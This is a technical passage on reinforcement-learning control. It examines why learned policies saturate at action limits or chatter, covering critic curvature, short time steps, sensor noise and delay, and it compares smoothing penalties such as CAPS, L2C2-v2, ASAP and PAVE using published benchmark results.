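Seyde and colleagues tested how far the theory explains ordinary reinforcement learning. They used PPO, SAC, MPO (another algorithm that learns a critic) and DreamerV2, a forerunner of DreamerV3 that learned from images. Such policies normally draw each action from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss for each motor, so each motor could receive only its largest or smallest command. They trained both kinds of policy on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that walk, run, spin objects or balance poles.

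The coin-toss policies did about as well as the Gaussian ones on most tasks. Some of the exceptions fit the theory. On a pole swing-up task whose reward includes an action penalty, the coin-toss policies balanced the pole but kept incurring the penalty for full thrust. Other exceptions probably came from the algorithms. SAC tended to converge too early on the pole tasks, and DreamerV2 did badly at spinning an object.

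The Gaussian policies could output any action in the range. To see which actions they used, Seyde and colleagues divided the range into 11 bins and recorded 1,000 steps of trained MPO policies. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the policies mostly used the outermost bins. On the swing-up task, the policy used extreme actions to raise the pole and actions near zero to hold it up.

Extreme actions also help a policy explore during training, which could have offset any harm from allowing only those actions. To separate the two effects, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate a Gaussian policy that had already been trained. Imitators limited to two actions per motor did almost as well as Gaussian imitators on every task except the humanoid. This is good evidence that the small differences between a Gaussian policy's actions and pure extremes rarely affected the score.

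The two kinds of policy also performed similarly when trained with different masses, body shapes and friction, and when sensor readings were noisy, stuck, missing or six steps late. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's body smooths out the jumps in its commands. A battery's stored energy averages its power in a similar way. Customers who see every price change have no such buffer, so we can infer little about tariffs from this result.

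Penalizing large actions can reduce these swings, but it can also prevent learning. When Seyde and colleagues gave rewards only for near-success and added a quadratic action penalty, the Gaussian policies learned to do nothing, as did policies with a third action of zero. The two-action policies solved the tasks because both actions incurred the same penalty. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) reports that a humanoid stopped moving under a quadratic action penalty. Penalizing only actions above a threshold reduced the time it spent at its action limits without stopping it. A battery policy could also learn to do nothing, since the cost of wear is certain from the first trade, while a profitable sequence of trades takes time to discover.

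### Later results: the reward is only part of the cause

A more recent comparison limits the claim that extreme actions are enough. In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) compared the two-action version of MPO with a method that starts with three actions per motor and grows to as many as nine. Two-action MPO scored highest of any method on both walker tasks, with 738 against 713 for running. On the cheetah, it averaged 648 against 788, and its results varied widely between training runs. The methods also differ in many ways other than the number of actions, so the cheetah gap can't be used to measure the effect of leaving out intermediate actions.

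Nooranbakht and colleagues also found that the average learned values of the nine actions differed by only about 0.5% to 3%. These are averages over many states, so the choice of action could still matter a lot in a particular state. An action that is excellent in some states and terrible in others can have the same average as one that is mediocre in all of them.

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that training itself can create extreme actions. He, Zhou and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs, driven by 80 muscles, to walk. With the usual Gaussian policy, 89% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. With a beta distribution, which cannot produce values outside the allowed range, 15% were that close and the return was slightly higher, so the reward did not require the extremes.

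The Gaussian policy's random exploration only partly explained the extreme commands. With the randomness removed, 84% of commands in the same states were still near a limit, because the centres of the bell curves had moved there. He and colleagues traced part of the problem to entropy, a measure of randomness. PPO often receives a bonus for entropy so that it keeps exploring. Most PPO programs calculate entropy before fitting the action into the allowed range, so the bonus widens the bell curve but does not keep its centre away from the limits. If entropy is calculated afterwards, the bonus also pulls the centre inwards.

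| Entropy bonus (walking task, smooth limits) | Commands near a limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated before fitting | 71% | 13,829 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 |
| Calculated after fitting | 19% | 15,539 |

On a second task, in which a simulated dog had to stand, moving the calculation reduced direct jumps between opposite limits from 4.7 to 0.06 per second. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that how often actions were near a limit depended on the algorithm. In one humanoid maze, the rate was 0.7% with one algorithm and 92.3% with another. On several other tasks, the two algorithms had similar rates.

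### Telling a correct swing from a mistake

A policy that swings between extremes may be maximizing a reward that omits a relevant penalty, or it may have failed to learn. The muscle experiments illustrate a third possibility: different actions may earn nearly the same reward, so details of the training determine which ones the policy ends up taking.

The share of time a policy spends at its action limits cannot distinguish these cases. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tested policies on a cart that had to reach a target and slow down there as quickly as possible. The best solution is full thrust one way, then a single switch to full thrust the other way. With one point deducted per step, a hand-tuned version of this rule scored −30.3. Standard SAC scored −31.6, although its thrust was above 90% of the maximum in only 32% of steps. Shamass then changed the training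 to push actions harder towards the limits. The new policy was at the limits in 99% of steps, but it scored −195.5 and reached the target in only 2% of runs because it had not learned when to switch.

Switching is hard to learn because, as Bahari Kordabad and colleagues explain, a small adjustment to a bang-bang policy leaves the action unchanged in most states but changes it enormously near a switching point. The training signal is therefore almost always near zero and occasionally huge. They began with a smoothed version of the battery policy and gradually sharpened it, which made learning faster and steadier.

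Large updates can also push a policy's actions toward their limits. Many policies bound their actions with the function tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes how a high learning rate can push a flight controller into this flat region, where it responds to small tracking errors with aggressive commands. The gradient that could move the controller back out is also weaker there.

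The most reliable way to check whether the reward requires the swings is to solve a small version of the problem exactly and compare the solution's actions with the learned policy's, as Shamass did with the cart and Bahari Kordabad and colleagues did with the battery. If the problem is too large to solve exactly, one can train several algorithms on the same reward. If a policy that swings less earns as much reward, the swings are not required. If every such policy earns less, the swings probably increase the reward, though all the algorithms could share a weakness. Capping the actions of a finished policy is quicker but less reliable, because the policy was not trained with the cap.

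An operator can check whether the reward is missing a cost by charging the recorded actions for wear, losses and price impact. If the profit disappears, the reward was wrong, whether or not the policy maximized it correctly. The next step is to add the cost and train again. In the battery example, the power at a price of 51 should then fall from 1 MW to 0.025 MW. If the battery still trades at full power, the fault lies in the learning, perhaps in the critic's errors.

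## Why do learned policies change their actions so rapidly?

Errors in the critic can also make a policy chatter without pushing its actions to their limits. If the action the critic values most differs sharply between two almost identical states, the policy's action does too. Short time steps, noisy observations and late or missing information can also cause chatter.

### How the critic's shape affects the policy

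In algorithms such as TD3 and SAC, the policy learns to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a), called the greedy action a*(s). With one state variable and one action, Q is a curve over the possible actions, and the greedy action lies at its peak, where the slope is zero:

∂Q/∂a = 0 at a = a*(s)

When the state changes slightly, the peak moves and the greedy action has to move with it to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to s gives

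Q_sa + Q_aa · (da*/ds) = 0, so da*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa

Q_sa is the mixed second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes as the state changes. Q_aa is the curvature, which is negative at a peak and close to zero if the peak is nearly flat. With several states and actions, both become tables of second derivatives called Hessians, and the sensitivity is minus the inverse of the action Hessian times the mixed Hessian. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* derives this formula. So if the mixed Hessian is at most M in size and the peak curves downwards by at least μ in every direction, the Lipschitz constant of the greedy policy is at most M/μ.

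A simple critic reaches this bound exactly:

Q = −(μ/2)a² + M·s·a

Suppose the slope of the action-value function with respect to the action a is −μa + Ms, where s is the state and μ is positive. The greedy action maximizes this function, so it is the action where the slope is zero, a = (M/μ)s. With M = 1 and μ = 0.01, the greedy action is 100 times the state, so an observation error of 0.01 changes the action by 1, which is half of a range from −1 to +1. With μ = 1, the same error changes the action by only 0.01.

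The greedy action is most erratic where the peak is flattest, which is also where erratic actions lower the critic's Q estimate the least, so training gets little signal to correct them. Moving the action by 1 from the peak lowers Q by μ/2, which is 0.005 when μ = 0.01 and 0.5 when μ = 1.

The formula fails when the best action is at a limit of the action range. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field* argues that policies rarely choose such actions in practice, but Seyde and colleagues found that trained policies chose them most of the time on several tasks. The bound doesn't cover a critic with two peaks of almost equal height, where a tiny change of state can make the lower peak the higher one and cause the greedy action to jump to it.

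### Smoothing the critic instead of the policy

The same paper introduces PAVE, a method that adds three terms to the critic's training objective and does not change the policy's training. The first term adds a little noise to the state and penalizes the critic if its slope with respect to the action changes. The second penalizes changes in that slope between consecutive states, which reduces M in the directions the system moves. A flat critic would minimize both terms, so the third penalizes the critic unless it curves downwards by a minimum amount.

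The table gives smoothness scores (Sm) for TD3, averaged over five training runs. The middle column shows the best of three methods that penalize the policy instead. The last column gives the share of visited states where the critic curved downwards in every direction, as the bound requires.

| Task | No smoothing | Best policy-side method | PAVE | Curvature condition met, before and after PAVE |
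|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.809 | 0.669 | 0.541 | 35%, 84% |
| Pendulum | 1.590 | 0.464 | 0.351 | 47%, 100% |
| Reacher | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 100%, 99% |
| Ant | 2.039 | 1.796 | 1.768 | 17%, 66% |
| Hopper | 2.715 | 1.642 | 0.950 | 26%, 86% |
| Walker | 1.990 | 1.366 | 1.272 | 14%, 64% |

PAVE also had a higher average return than plain TD3 on every task except Reacher. Its lead in smoothness was clear on Hopper but tiny on Reacher and Ant. With SAC, PAVE was the smoothest on only two of the six tasks. The policy-side method of Kwak and Hwang was smoother than PAVE on Ant, Hopper and Walker, but its return was lower on Hopper and Walker.

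Without PAVE, the critic met the curvature condition in only 14% to 47% of visited states on five of the tasks. The paper therefore presents M/μ as a motivation for the method rather than a guarantee, but the measurements mostly fit the theory. Reacher, the only task whose critic always met the condition, also had by far the lowest Sm. On Pendulum, PAVE reduced how often the critic's slope reversed direction between consecutive steps from 25% to 2%. On Ant, where Sm improved least, it reduced these reversals only from 36% to 33%.

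The evidence on the curvature term is less consistent. In one set of runs on Walker, the two terms that reduce M, used without the curvature term, raised Sm from 1.83 to 2.10, which the paper presents as proof that reducing M is not enough. In another set on the same task, they lowered Sm from 1.99 to 1.50. Adding the curvature term gave the lowest Sm both times, but the results vary so much that the size of its contribution is uncertain.

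### Do policy-side penalties only treat a symptom?

*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field* claims that the critic causes oscillation and that penalties on the policy treat a symptom. The paper's measurements on LunarLander support only part of this, because smoothing the critic was enough to smooth the policy but was not necessary. The penalty of Mysore and colleagues lowered Sm from 1.809 to 0.702 and raised the average return from 228 to 249, even though it left the critic slightly worse than before. The largest mixed derivative rose from 990 to 1,218, and the share of states that met the curvature condition fell from 35% to 28%. PAVE, which smooths the critic, reached an Sm of 0.541 alone, and adding the penalty gave no improvement, at 0.543.

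According to the paper, policy-side penalties should also reduce the return, because a policy smoother than the greedy action has to move off the peak. But the example above suggests that this loss is small where the peak is flat, which is also where the greedy action is most sensitive. The results of Ahn and colleagues are consistent with this. A penalty on the policy's changes over time cut Sm by 63% on average, without lowering the mean return on Ant, Hopper or Walker. They did not test PAVE, so the two approaches still need a direct comparison.

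The critic's shape also cannot explain every case of chatter, because PPO chatters too and doesn't train its policy by following the slope of Q. In the same experiments, PPO without smoothing had an Sm of 1.68 on Walker, compared with 1.27 for SAC.

### Why short time steps make actions hard to rank

When a robot acts dozens of times a second, a single action has almost no effect on the return, so it is hard to train a critic to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Baird described this problem in the 1990s, and *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proved that it occurs in a general setting.

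Suppose the policy holds each action for a time δ. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a)·δ + γ^δ · V(s′)

where r is the reward per second and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The choice of action affects the reward for only δ seconds, and it moves the state by an amount proportional to δ. As δ shrinks, everything that depends on the action shrinks with it, but the value of the current state, V(s), does not:

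Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δ·A(s, a)

A is the advantage per second. If one action is better than another by 1 per second, it is better by only 0.01 per step at 100 steps per second. The critic's errors don't automatically shrink as the steps get shorter. The table assumes that each estimate of Q has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Decisions per second | True difference in Q | Chance of ranking the worse action first |
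|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | almost 0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 49% |

At 1,000 decisions a second, the policy does little better than chance at choosing the better action. If the critic's errors differ from one state to the next, the preferred action keeps changing and the policy chatters. If neighbouring states have similar errors, as they may with a smooth critic, the policy keeps making the same mistake.

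Random changes in the system make the ranking harder still. Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, explains that the useful part of the training signal shrinks in proportion to the time step, but the random part shrinks only with its square root. Making the time step 100 times shorter cuts the useful part by a factor of 100 but the random part by only a factor of 10.

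Shorter time steps also make exploration less effective. Random actions chosen afresh at each step increasingly cancel out, so the agent learns little about what a sustained change would do. They also make the agent's behaviour jerky during training. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025) give this as one reason to avoid random policies at high frequencies.

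The right discount factor also depends on the control rate. With γ = 0.99 per step, a policy's effective horizon is about 100 steps, which is 100 seconds at one step per second but only one second at 100 steps per second. Adjusting γ keeps the horizon fixed in seconds. But then, as *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) points out, the learning algorithm has to divide credit for the same result among many more actions.

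Tallec and colleagues tested DDPG, a forerunner of TD3, with different step lengths. As the steps got shorter, DDPG's return fell on Ant and on a cheetah robot and became more variable on Pendulum. Their alternative learned V and A separately, so small differences between actions did not get lost in the much larger V. This method was robust to step length on Pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker, but less clearly so on the cheetah. The experiments show that short steps damage learning, but they measured return and not smoothness, so the link to chatter is an inference.

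Later work found the same weakness in other algorithms. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, studied critics that predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. In simulated option trading at 35 decisions a second, a standard critic of this kind struggled to distinguish continuing the episode from ending it immediately for a return of zero. Separating V from A is not a complete solution. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) criticises this approach for requiring two linked functions to be trained together. Nguyen's method trains them alternately, and in a minute-by-minute trading test it made a 21% profit in one quarter, nearly double that of the next-best method. However, one quarter is a short test,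 and profit does not measure how often the policy reversed its trades.

Robots that learn by copying demonstrations provide more direct evidence of jitter. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) reports that high-frequency actions were much harder for two robot models to learn and made them jitter noticeably, although a third model improved. Copying demonstrations doesn't require a critic, so shrinking differences in Q are probably not the only reason short time steps are hard to learn.

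### What observation noise adds

Suppose the policy sees the true state s plus an error ε. With J for the policy's Jacobian, the action changes at the rate

da/dt = J·(ds/dt) + J·(dε/dt)

Ahn and colleagues use this split to derive a limit on the size of the change:

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J·(ds/dt)‖ + ‖J‖·‖dε/dt‖

The change in action caused by the system's motion depends only on how sensitive the policy is in the direction the state is moving. Noise can point in any direction, so the change it causes depends on the policy's greatest sensitivity. This is why a policy can be smooth in a simulator and chatter on a real device. Suppose a heater's policy is a = 0.5e + 20w, where e is the temperature error and w is a second reading that never changes in the simulator. The factor of 20 then has no effect on smoothness in the simulator, but on a real sensor, an error of 0.01 in w changes the heater's output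 by 0.2.

When a policy takes readings more often, noise accounts for more of the change between them. Suppose a room warms by 0.6 degrees a minute, and each temperature reading has an independent error of about 0.1 degrees. Between readings a minute apart, the true temperature changes by 0.6 degrees and the error typically changes by 0.14. Between readings a second apart, the true temperature changes by only 0.01 degrees but the error still typically changes by 0.14, so a policy that reacts to each reading reacts mostly to noise.

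Ahn and colleagues trained policies and then added noise to their observations. They report the noise as a percentage of each observed quantity's normal spread.

| Policy, without smoothing | Sm, no noise | Sm, up to 10% noise | Sm, up to 50% noise | Return, no noise | Return, up to 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Hopper | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.94 | 2,658 | 1,343 |
| SAC on Hopper | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2,656 | 1,114 |
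| PPO on Walker | 1.68 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 3,510 | 1,652 |
| SAC on Walker | 1.27 | 1.58 | 2.59 | 4,189 | 2,902 |

Noise made every policy less smooth, but the scores, where higher means less smooth, were already high without it. For SAC on Walker, the score with no noise was 80% of the score with 10% noise. In these simulations, noise therefore mostly worsened rapid action changes that were already present.

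Smoothing the critic gave only limited protection against noise. On Walker, PAVE's Sm rose from 1.30 with 1% noise to 1.86 with 10% noise. At 10% noise, a policy-side penalty scored 1.83 and plain TD3 scored 2.39. PAVE's return stayed at about 5,550 throughout.

### Delay and missing information

With one step of delay, the thermostat with a gain of 1 cycled forever because it kept correcting an error that it had already corrected. It can avoid this by remembering its last action. Since the current error is the previous error minus the previous action, the policy can set

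a(t) = e(t−1) − a(t−1)

This equals the current error, so the thermostat removes the error in one step and then stops. With a delay of several steps, it needs to store that many past actions. The calculation depends on knowing how the room responds, and it can't account for a window opened after the last available reading.

A policy can also oscillate because its observations lack an important quantity. Suppose a policy accelerates a frictionless cart towards a target in proportion to the cart's distance x from it, so that x″ = −kx. For any positive k, the cart reaches the target at full speed, overshoots and swings back and forth forever. If the policy can also observe the cart's velocity, it can brake. The motion then follows x″ = −kx − cx′, and the swings die out if c is positive. Similarly, a tariff policy that observes today's consumption but not whether it is rising or falling may keep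 raising the price after demand has started to fall.

These problems often don't appear in simulation. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a four-legged robot built for research, explains that a simulator typically applies an action, advances its clock and then reads the observation. The clock doesn't advance while the policy computes its next action, so the simulation has none of the delay between observing and acting that this computation causes on the real robot.

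Seyde and colleagues' tests with late, missing and noisy readings also included walking robots trained with penalties on large actions and on changes in action. The penalties smoothed the actions but made the robots only slightly more robust to the faulty readings, and they reduced the four-legged robot's ordinary reward. Smooth actions therefore seem to offer little protection against late readings. However, the tests measured reward, so they don't show whether delay made the actions oscillate more.

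*PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of acting on old information. A policy trained on widely spaced data failed to keep a system balanced when it acted at the same interval as the data. Without further training, the same policy kept the system balanced for the full ten seconds in every test when it updated its action every 0.02 seconds. Holding an action for a whole step is like adding a delay of half a step on average, so more frequent updates gave the policy fresher information. An ordinary Q-learning policy still failed after about 1.3 seconds with the faster updates. The paper attributes this failure to the small differences between the values that policy's critic gave to different actions.

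Having a policy make decisions less often to make learning easier can therefore hurt its performance. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) reduced the rate from about 31 to 8 decisions per second, as slow sensors or communication might require. The paper's own controller lost little performance, but the others lost considerably more.

### Which causes apply to hourly prices?

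A flat critic is likely to cause problems in pricing as well as in robotics. In the earlier example, where customers buy 100 − p units at price p, revenue peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50. At a price of 45 or 55, it is 2,475, which is 1% less. Errors of 1% in the critic are therefore enough to make any price in that range look best. If the errors change from hour to hour, the price could keep moving between 45 and 55 with almost no loss of revenue, but customers would notice the changes.

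Short time steps mainly affect fast control, but the number of decisions matters more than their length in seconds. Tallec and colleagues expect the same problem wherever value comes from many small actions. A tariff policy that maximizes a year's revenue makes 8,760 hourly decisions, as many as a robot acting 100 times a second makes in 88 seconds. If one price brings in 10% more revenue than another for one hour, the difference is about 0.001% of the year's total. With a ten-hour horizon, it is 1% of the total, which is much easier to learn, but a horizon that short would ignore customers who change their habits over several weeks.

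Sensor noise is mostly a problem for fast control, since demand usually changes in an hour by far more than a meter's error. Forecasts are a more likely source of noise in a tariff. If the price rises by 1 cent for every 10 megawatts of forecast demand, a forecast that moves up and down by 20 megawatts changes the price by 2 cents each time, even if actual demand stays the same.

Delay may matter most for slow decisions, because billing data and customers' reactions can arrive many steps late. A utility that sets hourly prices from week-old consumption data is 168 steps behind. For the thermostat, a delay that long would lower the largest stable gain from 2 to about 0.009. The limit will differ for real customers, but a pricing policy trained in a simulator with immediate data could easily react far too strongly when its data arrive a week late.

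## Do training penalties on changes of action work?

The most direct remedy for a policy that reacts too strongly is to penalize changes in its action during training. Almost every published test of these smoothing penalties found that they made actions smoother. The evidence is less clear on how much they reduce return, and on whether the refinements since 2020 do better than the original penalty with a well-chosen weight.

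### A charge in the reward or in the loss

A designer can put the penalty in the reward:

new reward = r − c·(a(t) − a(t−1))²

The critic then learns that jumpy actions lead to lower returns, and the policy learns from the critic. Alternatively, the designer can add the penalty to the policy's loss, the quantity that training minimizes when it adjusts the policy's network:

loss = −Q(s, π(s)) + λ·(π(s′) − π(s))²

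Here π(s) is the action the policy takes in state s, s′ is the next state in the recorded data, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second term does not depend on the critic. The training program can calculate exactly how each parameter of the policy network affects the difference between the two actions.

Mysore and colleagues prefer to put the penalty in the policy's loss rather than in the reward, because a critic is only a learned estimate and may convey fine distinctions poorly. Smoothness depends only on the policy's own actions, so it can be computed without an estimate. A penalty in the reward also depends on the previous action. If the observation omits that action, the same action in the same state earns different rewards at different times, and the critic's inputs don't explain the difference.

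Penalizing changes in the reward has the advantage of accounting for how the action in s affects s′, whereas a loss penalty treats both states as fixed. A reward penalty can also have a unit, such as euros per change of action. Real costs of changing the action, such as wear on a switch, therefore belong in the reward. A loss penalty makes more sense for changes caused by errors in learning.

The thermostat from the first section shows what a loss penalty gives up. Suppose training minimizes the next squared temperature error plus λ times the squared change in action. Without the penalty, the best gain is k = 1, which removes the error in one step. With it, training settles where

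1 − k = λk³

For λ = 1, the gain is 0.68, so each step removes 68% of the error instead of all of it, and the return is lower. But when readings arrive one step late, a gain of 1 makes the temperature cycle forever, while a gain of 0.68 lets the oscillation die out. A penalty can therefore lower the return in a simulator and still improve control of a real device.

### Can a reward penalty make oscillation worse?

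Ahn and colleagues write that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent receives a reward only rarely, such as when it reaches a goal. They cite three earlier papers for this and add no measurements of their own. One of the three, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021), describes a reward penalty as the straightforward fix but instead trains a second network that uses the state and the last action to set the probability of repeating that action.

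Penalties on changes of action may work poorly when rewards are sparse because the critic has little else to learn from. If the critic cannot observe the previous action, the penalty acts like random noise in the reward, and a noisy critic can cause chatter. This remains a guess until someone compares critics that observe the previous action with critics that don't.

The warning should not be extended to all reward penalties. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, exclude reward penalties from their study, saying that these depend heavily on the task and "rarely yield sufficient results", and citing only Mysore and colleagues in support. But in the humanoid experiments described below, where the robot earned a reward at every step, a reward penalty gave the smoothest actions by one measure.

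### CAPS, the starting point

Mysore and colleagues called their method Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It adds two penalties to the policy's loss:

temporal penalty = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

spatial penalty = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

The bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the absolute difference when the action is a single number. The state s̄ is drawn at random from a bell curve around s_t, about as wide as the expected sensor error. Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal penalty to be enough in an accurate simulator, and added the spatial one to help the policy cope with noise and differences between the simulator and the real device.

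The first test of CAPS was the tracking task from the first section, in which agents had responded almost entirely with the largest action in either direction. They seemed unable to unlearn the oscillation they had picked up early in training. Agents trained with CAPS came much closer to the ideal response, an action equal to the gap between the agent's position and the target.

On four benchmark tasks with four algorithms, CAPS lowered the average smoothness score (Sm) in all 16 combinations. Some of the reductions were small compared with the variation between the 11 agents trained for each. On Pendulum, three of the four algorithms also lost return:

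| Algorithm | Return without CAPS | Return with CAPS | 1,000 × Sm without | 1,000 × Sm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −146 | −188 | 47.6 | 7.1 |
| SAC | −140 | −166 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| TD3 | −153 | −173 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| PPO | −669 | −590 | 9.3 | 8.1 |

PPO had hardly learned the task in either case. For the other three algorithms, the return became 13% to 29% worse, which Mysore and colleagues attribute to the smoother agents taking longer to raise the rod. But on the four-legged Ant, the average return rose with every algorithm, so a penalty does not always make the return worse.

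The drone trial produced the best-known result. The earlier learned controller, Neuroflight, used a complicated reward designed to encourage smooth control. Mysore and colleagues reduced the reward to tracking error and a minimum thrust, added CAPS, and tested the resulting controllers in flight on the same drone.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | 1,000 × Sm |
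|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS agents could fly, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight agents had been fit to fly. The comparison used the best of those Neuroflight agents.

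This is strong evidence that a learned controller can be made gentle enough for real motors, but weaker evidence that a loss penalty works better than a reward penalty, because the reward changed at the same time. The policy with only a spatial penalty drew the least current and tracked worst, so some of the reduction in current may come from responding less to the pilot.

### What later methods compare

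Most later methods keep the idea of a loss penalty and change which actions it compares, or how strongly it acts.

| Method | What the penalty compares |
|---|---|
| CAPS (2020) | Consecutive actions; also the actions in a state and a random neighbour |
| L2C2 (2022) | The actions in a state and a neighbour no further away than one step's movement |
| Grad-CAPS (2024) | Consecutive changes of action |
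| ASAP (January 2026) | An action and a prediction of it from the previous state; also consecutive changes |
| L2C2-v2 (June 2026) | As in L2C2, with most weight on the least smooth pairs |
| DAMPER (September 2026) | Consecutive actions, without working against the critic |
| CATS (October 2026) | Consecutive actions, with a weight that grows during training |

Grad-CAPS, the method in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalizes the difference between consecutive changes in action, so it penalizes actions that zigzag but not actions that change at a steady rate.

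Training could still reduce that penalty by making every change small. To prevent this, Grad-CAPS divides the penalty by the net movement over the two steps. Going up 15 and down 10 gives a difference of 25 and a net movement of 5, so the ratio is 5. Going up 3 and down 2, the same pattern at a fifth of the size, also gives a ratio of 5.

The final formula loses most of this property. To avoid dividing by numbers near zero, it multiplies the difference by tanh(1/net movement) instead. When a single action can range from −1 to +1, the net movement is at most 2, so the factor stays between 0.46 and 1. A zigzag a tenth as large therefore incurs roughly a tenth of the penalty, much as it would without this factor.

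Kwak and Hwang say the term in their method comes directly from Grad-CAPS, but they divide by tanh(net movement), which has a much stronger effect on small zigzags. The humanoid study below uses the plain squared difference. Results for "Grad-CAPS" in different papers therefore come from three different penalties.

On a simulated cheetah, SAC had a return of 13,060 without a penalty, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. But Grad-CAPS reduced the mean change of action by only 10%, against 39% for CAPS. On a humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the mean change by 34%, nearly as much as CAPS at 39%, and had the higher return, 8,014 against 7,076. The temporal weight was 1 in these tests. When the same researchers varied it on a simple tracking task, CAPS tracked better at lower weights but zigzagged more, so CAPS may have lost some of its return on the cheetah because the weight was too high for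 that task.

### Which states should have similar actions?

The spatial penalty in CAPS uses the same neighbourhood width everywhere, which can be too wide where a small difference matters, such as just before a robot's foot lands. Kobayashi's L2C2 scales the neighbourhood to how far the state has just moved, so it is narrow when the system is nearly still and wide when it moves fast.

In tests by Ahn and colleagues, L2C2 smoothed very little, changing SAC's Sm on Ant only from 2.286 to 2.276. Kobayashi and Yamanaka revisited the method and identified three faults in how it was programmed.

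L2C2 gives each neighbour a weight that falls with distance, which it measures by the largest offset in any observed quantity. The largest of n random offsets between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.96 for 27 quantities. Nearly every neighbour therefore counts as far away and gets close to the minimum weight.

Another fault is that L2C2's measure of the difference between two action distributions has a ceiling. When the distributions are far apart, a small adjustment hardly changes the measure, so training gets little signal where smoothing is most needed. L2C2 also averages the penalty over all sampled pairs, so some of the training goes toward pairs that are already smooth. The new version, L2C2-v2, rescales the distance so that the average weight is about ten times the minimum, uses a difference measure without a ceiling, and emphasizes the least smooth pairs.

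Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested L2C2-v2 on three tasks with two algorithms and 20 training runs each. Policies trained with it were smoother than those trained without a penalty in every case, and had a higher return in all but one. Removing the new difference measure or the emphasis on bad pairs made L2C2-v2 clearly worse. The rescaled distance had little effect, so the first fault, which it was meant to fix, probably mattered least. On the Ant task, which mainly rewards speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return.

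They also trained a policy for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and ran the real robot through the same sequence of commands ten times. The robot followed the commands about as accurately with L2C2-v2 as without it, but used less torque and energy. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over without L2C2-v2 but not with it. Both policies had smoothing penalties in their rewards, so the loss penalty improved on what the reward penalties achieved alone.

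ASAP, the method by Kwak and Hwang, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state, so it doesn't need made-up neighbours. An extra output of the policy network predicts the next action from the previous state, and the penalty pulls the actual action towards this prediction. Since the prediction is roughly an average over the possible next states, the policy becomes less sensitive to which of them occurred. ASAP also includes the version of Grad-CAPS described above.

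Most of ASAP's smoothing seems to come from the Grad-CAPS term. With PPO on Hopper, that term alone reduced Sm from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding the prediction term reduced it to 0.179. On Walker, Sm was 1.764 with neither term, 0.541 with the Grad-CAPS term and 0.345 with both. The prediction term raised Walker's average return from 2,659 to 3,128 but lowered Hopper's from 2,963 to 2,691.

### How a temporal penalty also smooths across states

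Ahn and colleagues studied the simplest option, the temporal penalty without a spatial one, and proved that it does more than researchers had assumed. Researchers had thought that it could not protect against sensor noise, because it only compares states along the path the system takes.

Take a state s′, and let u and v be two states, chosen independently, from which the system may have reached it. Let ā be the average action over all such states. A standard identity splits the average squared distance between the actions before s′ and the action in s′ into two parts:

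E‖π(u) − π(s′)‖² = ½·E‖π(u) − π(v)‖² + ‖ā − π(s′)‖²

E means the average. The left side is the squared temporal penalty for steps that end in s′. Averaging over all s′ turns it into the whole temporal penalty, L_T. The average of ‖π(u) − π(v)‖² becomes L_S, which measures how much actions differ between states that share a next state. The last term cannot be negative, so

L_S ≤ 2·L_T

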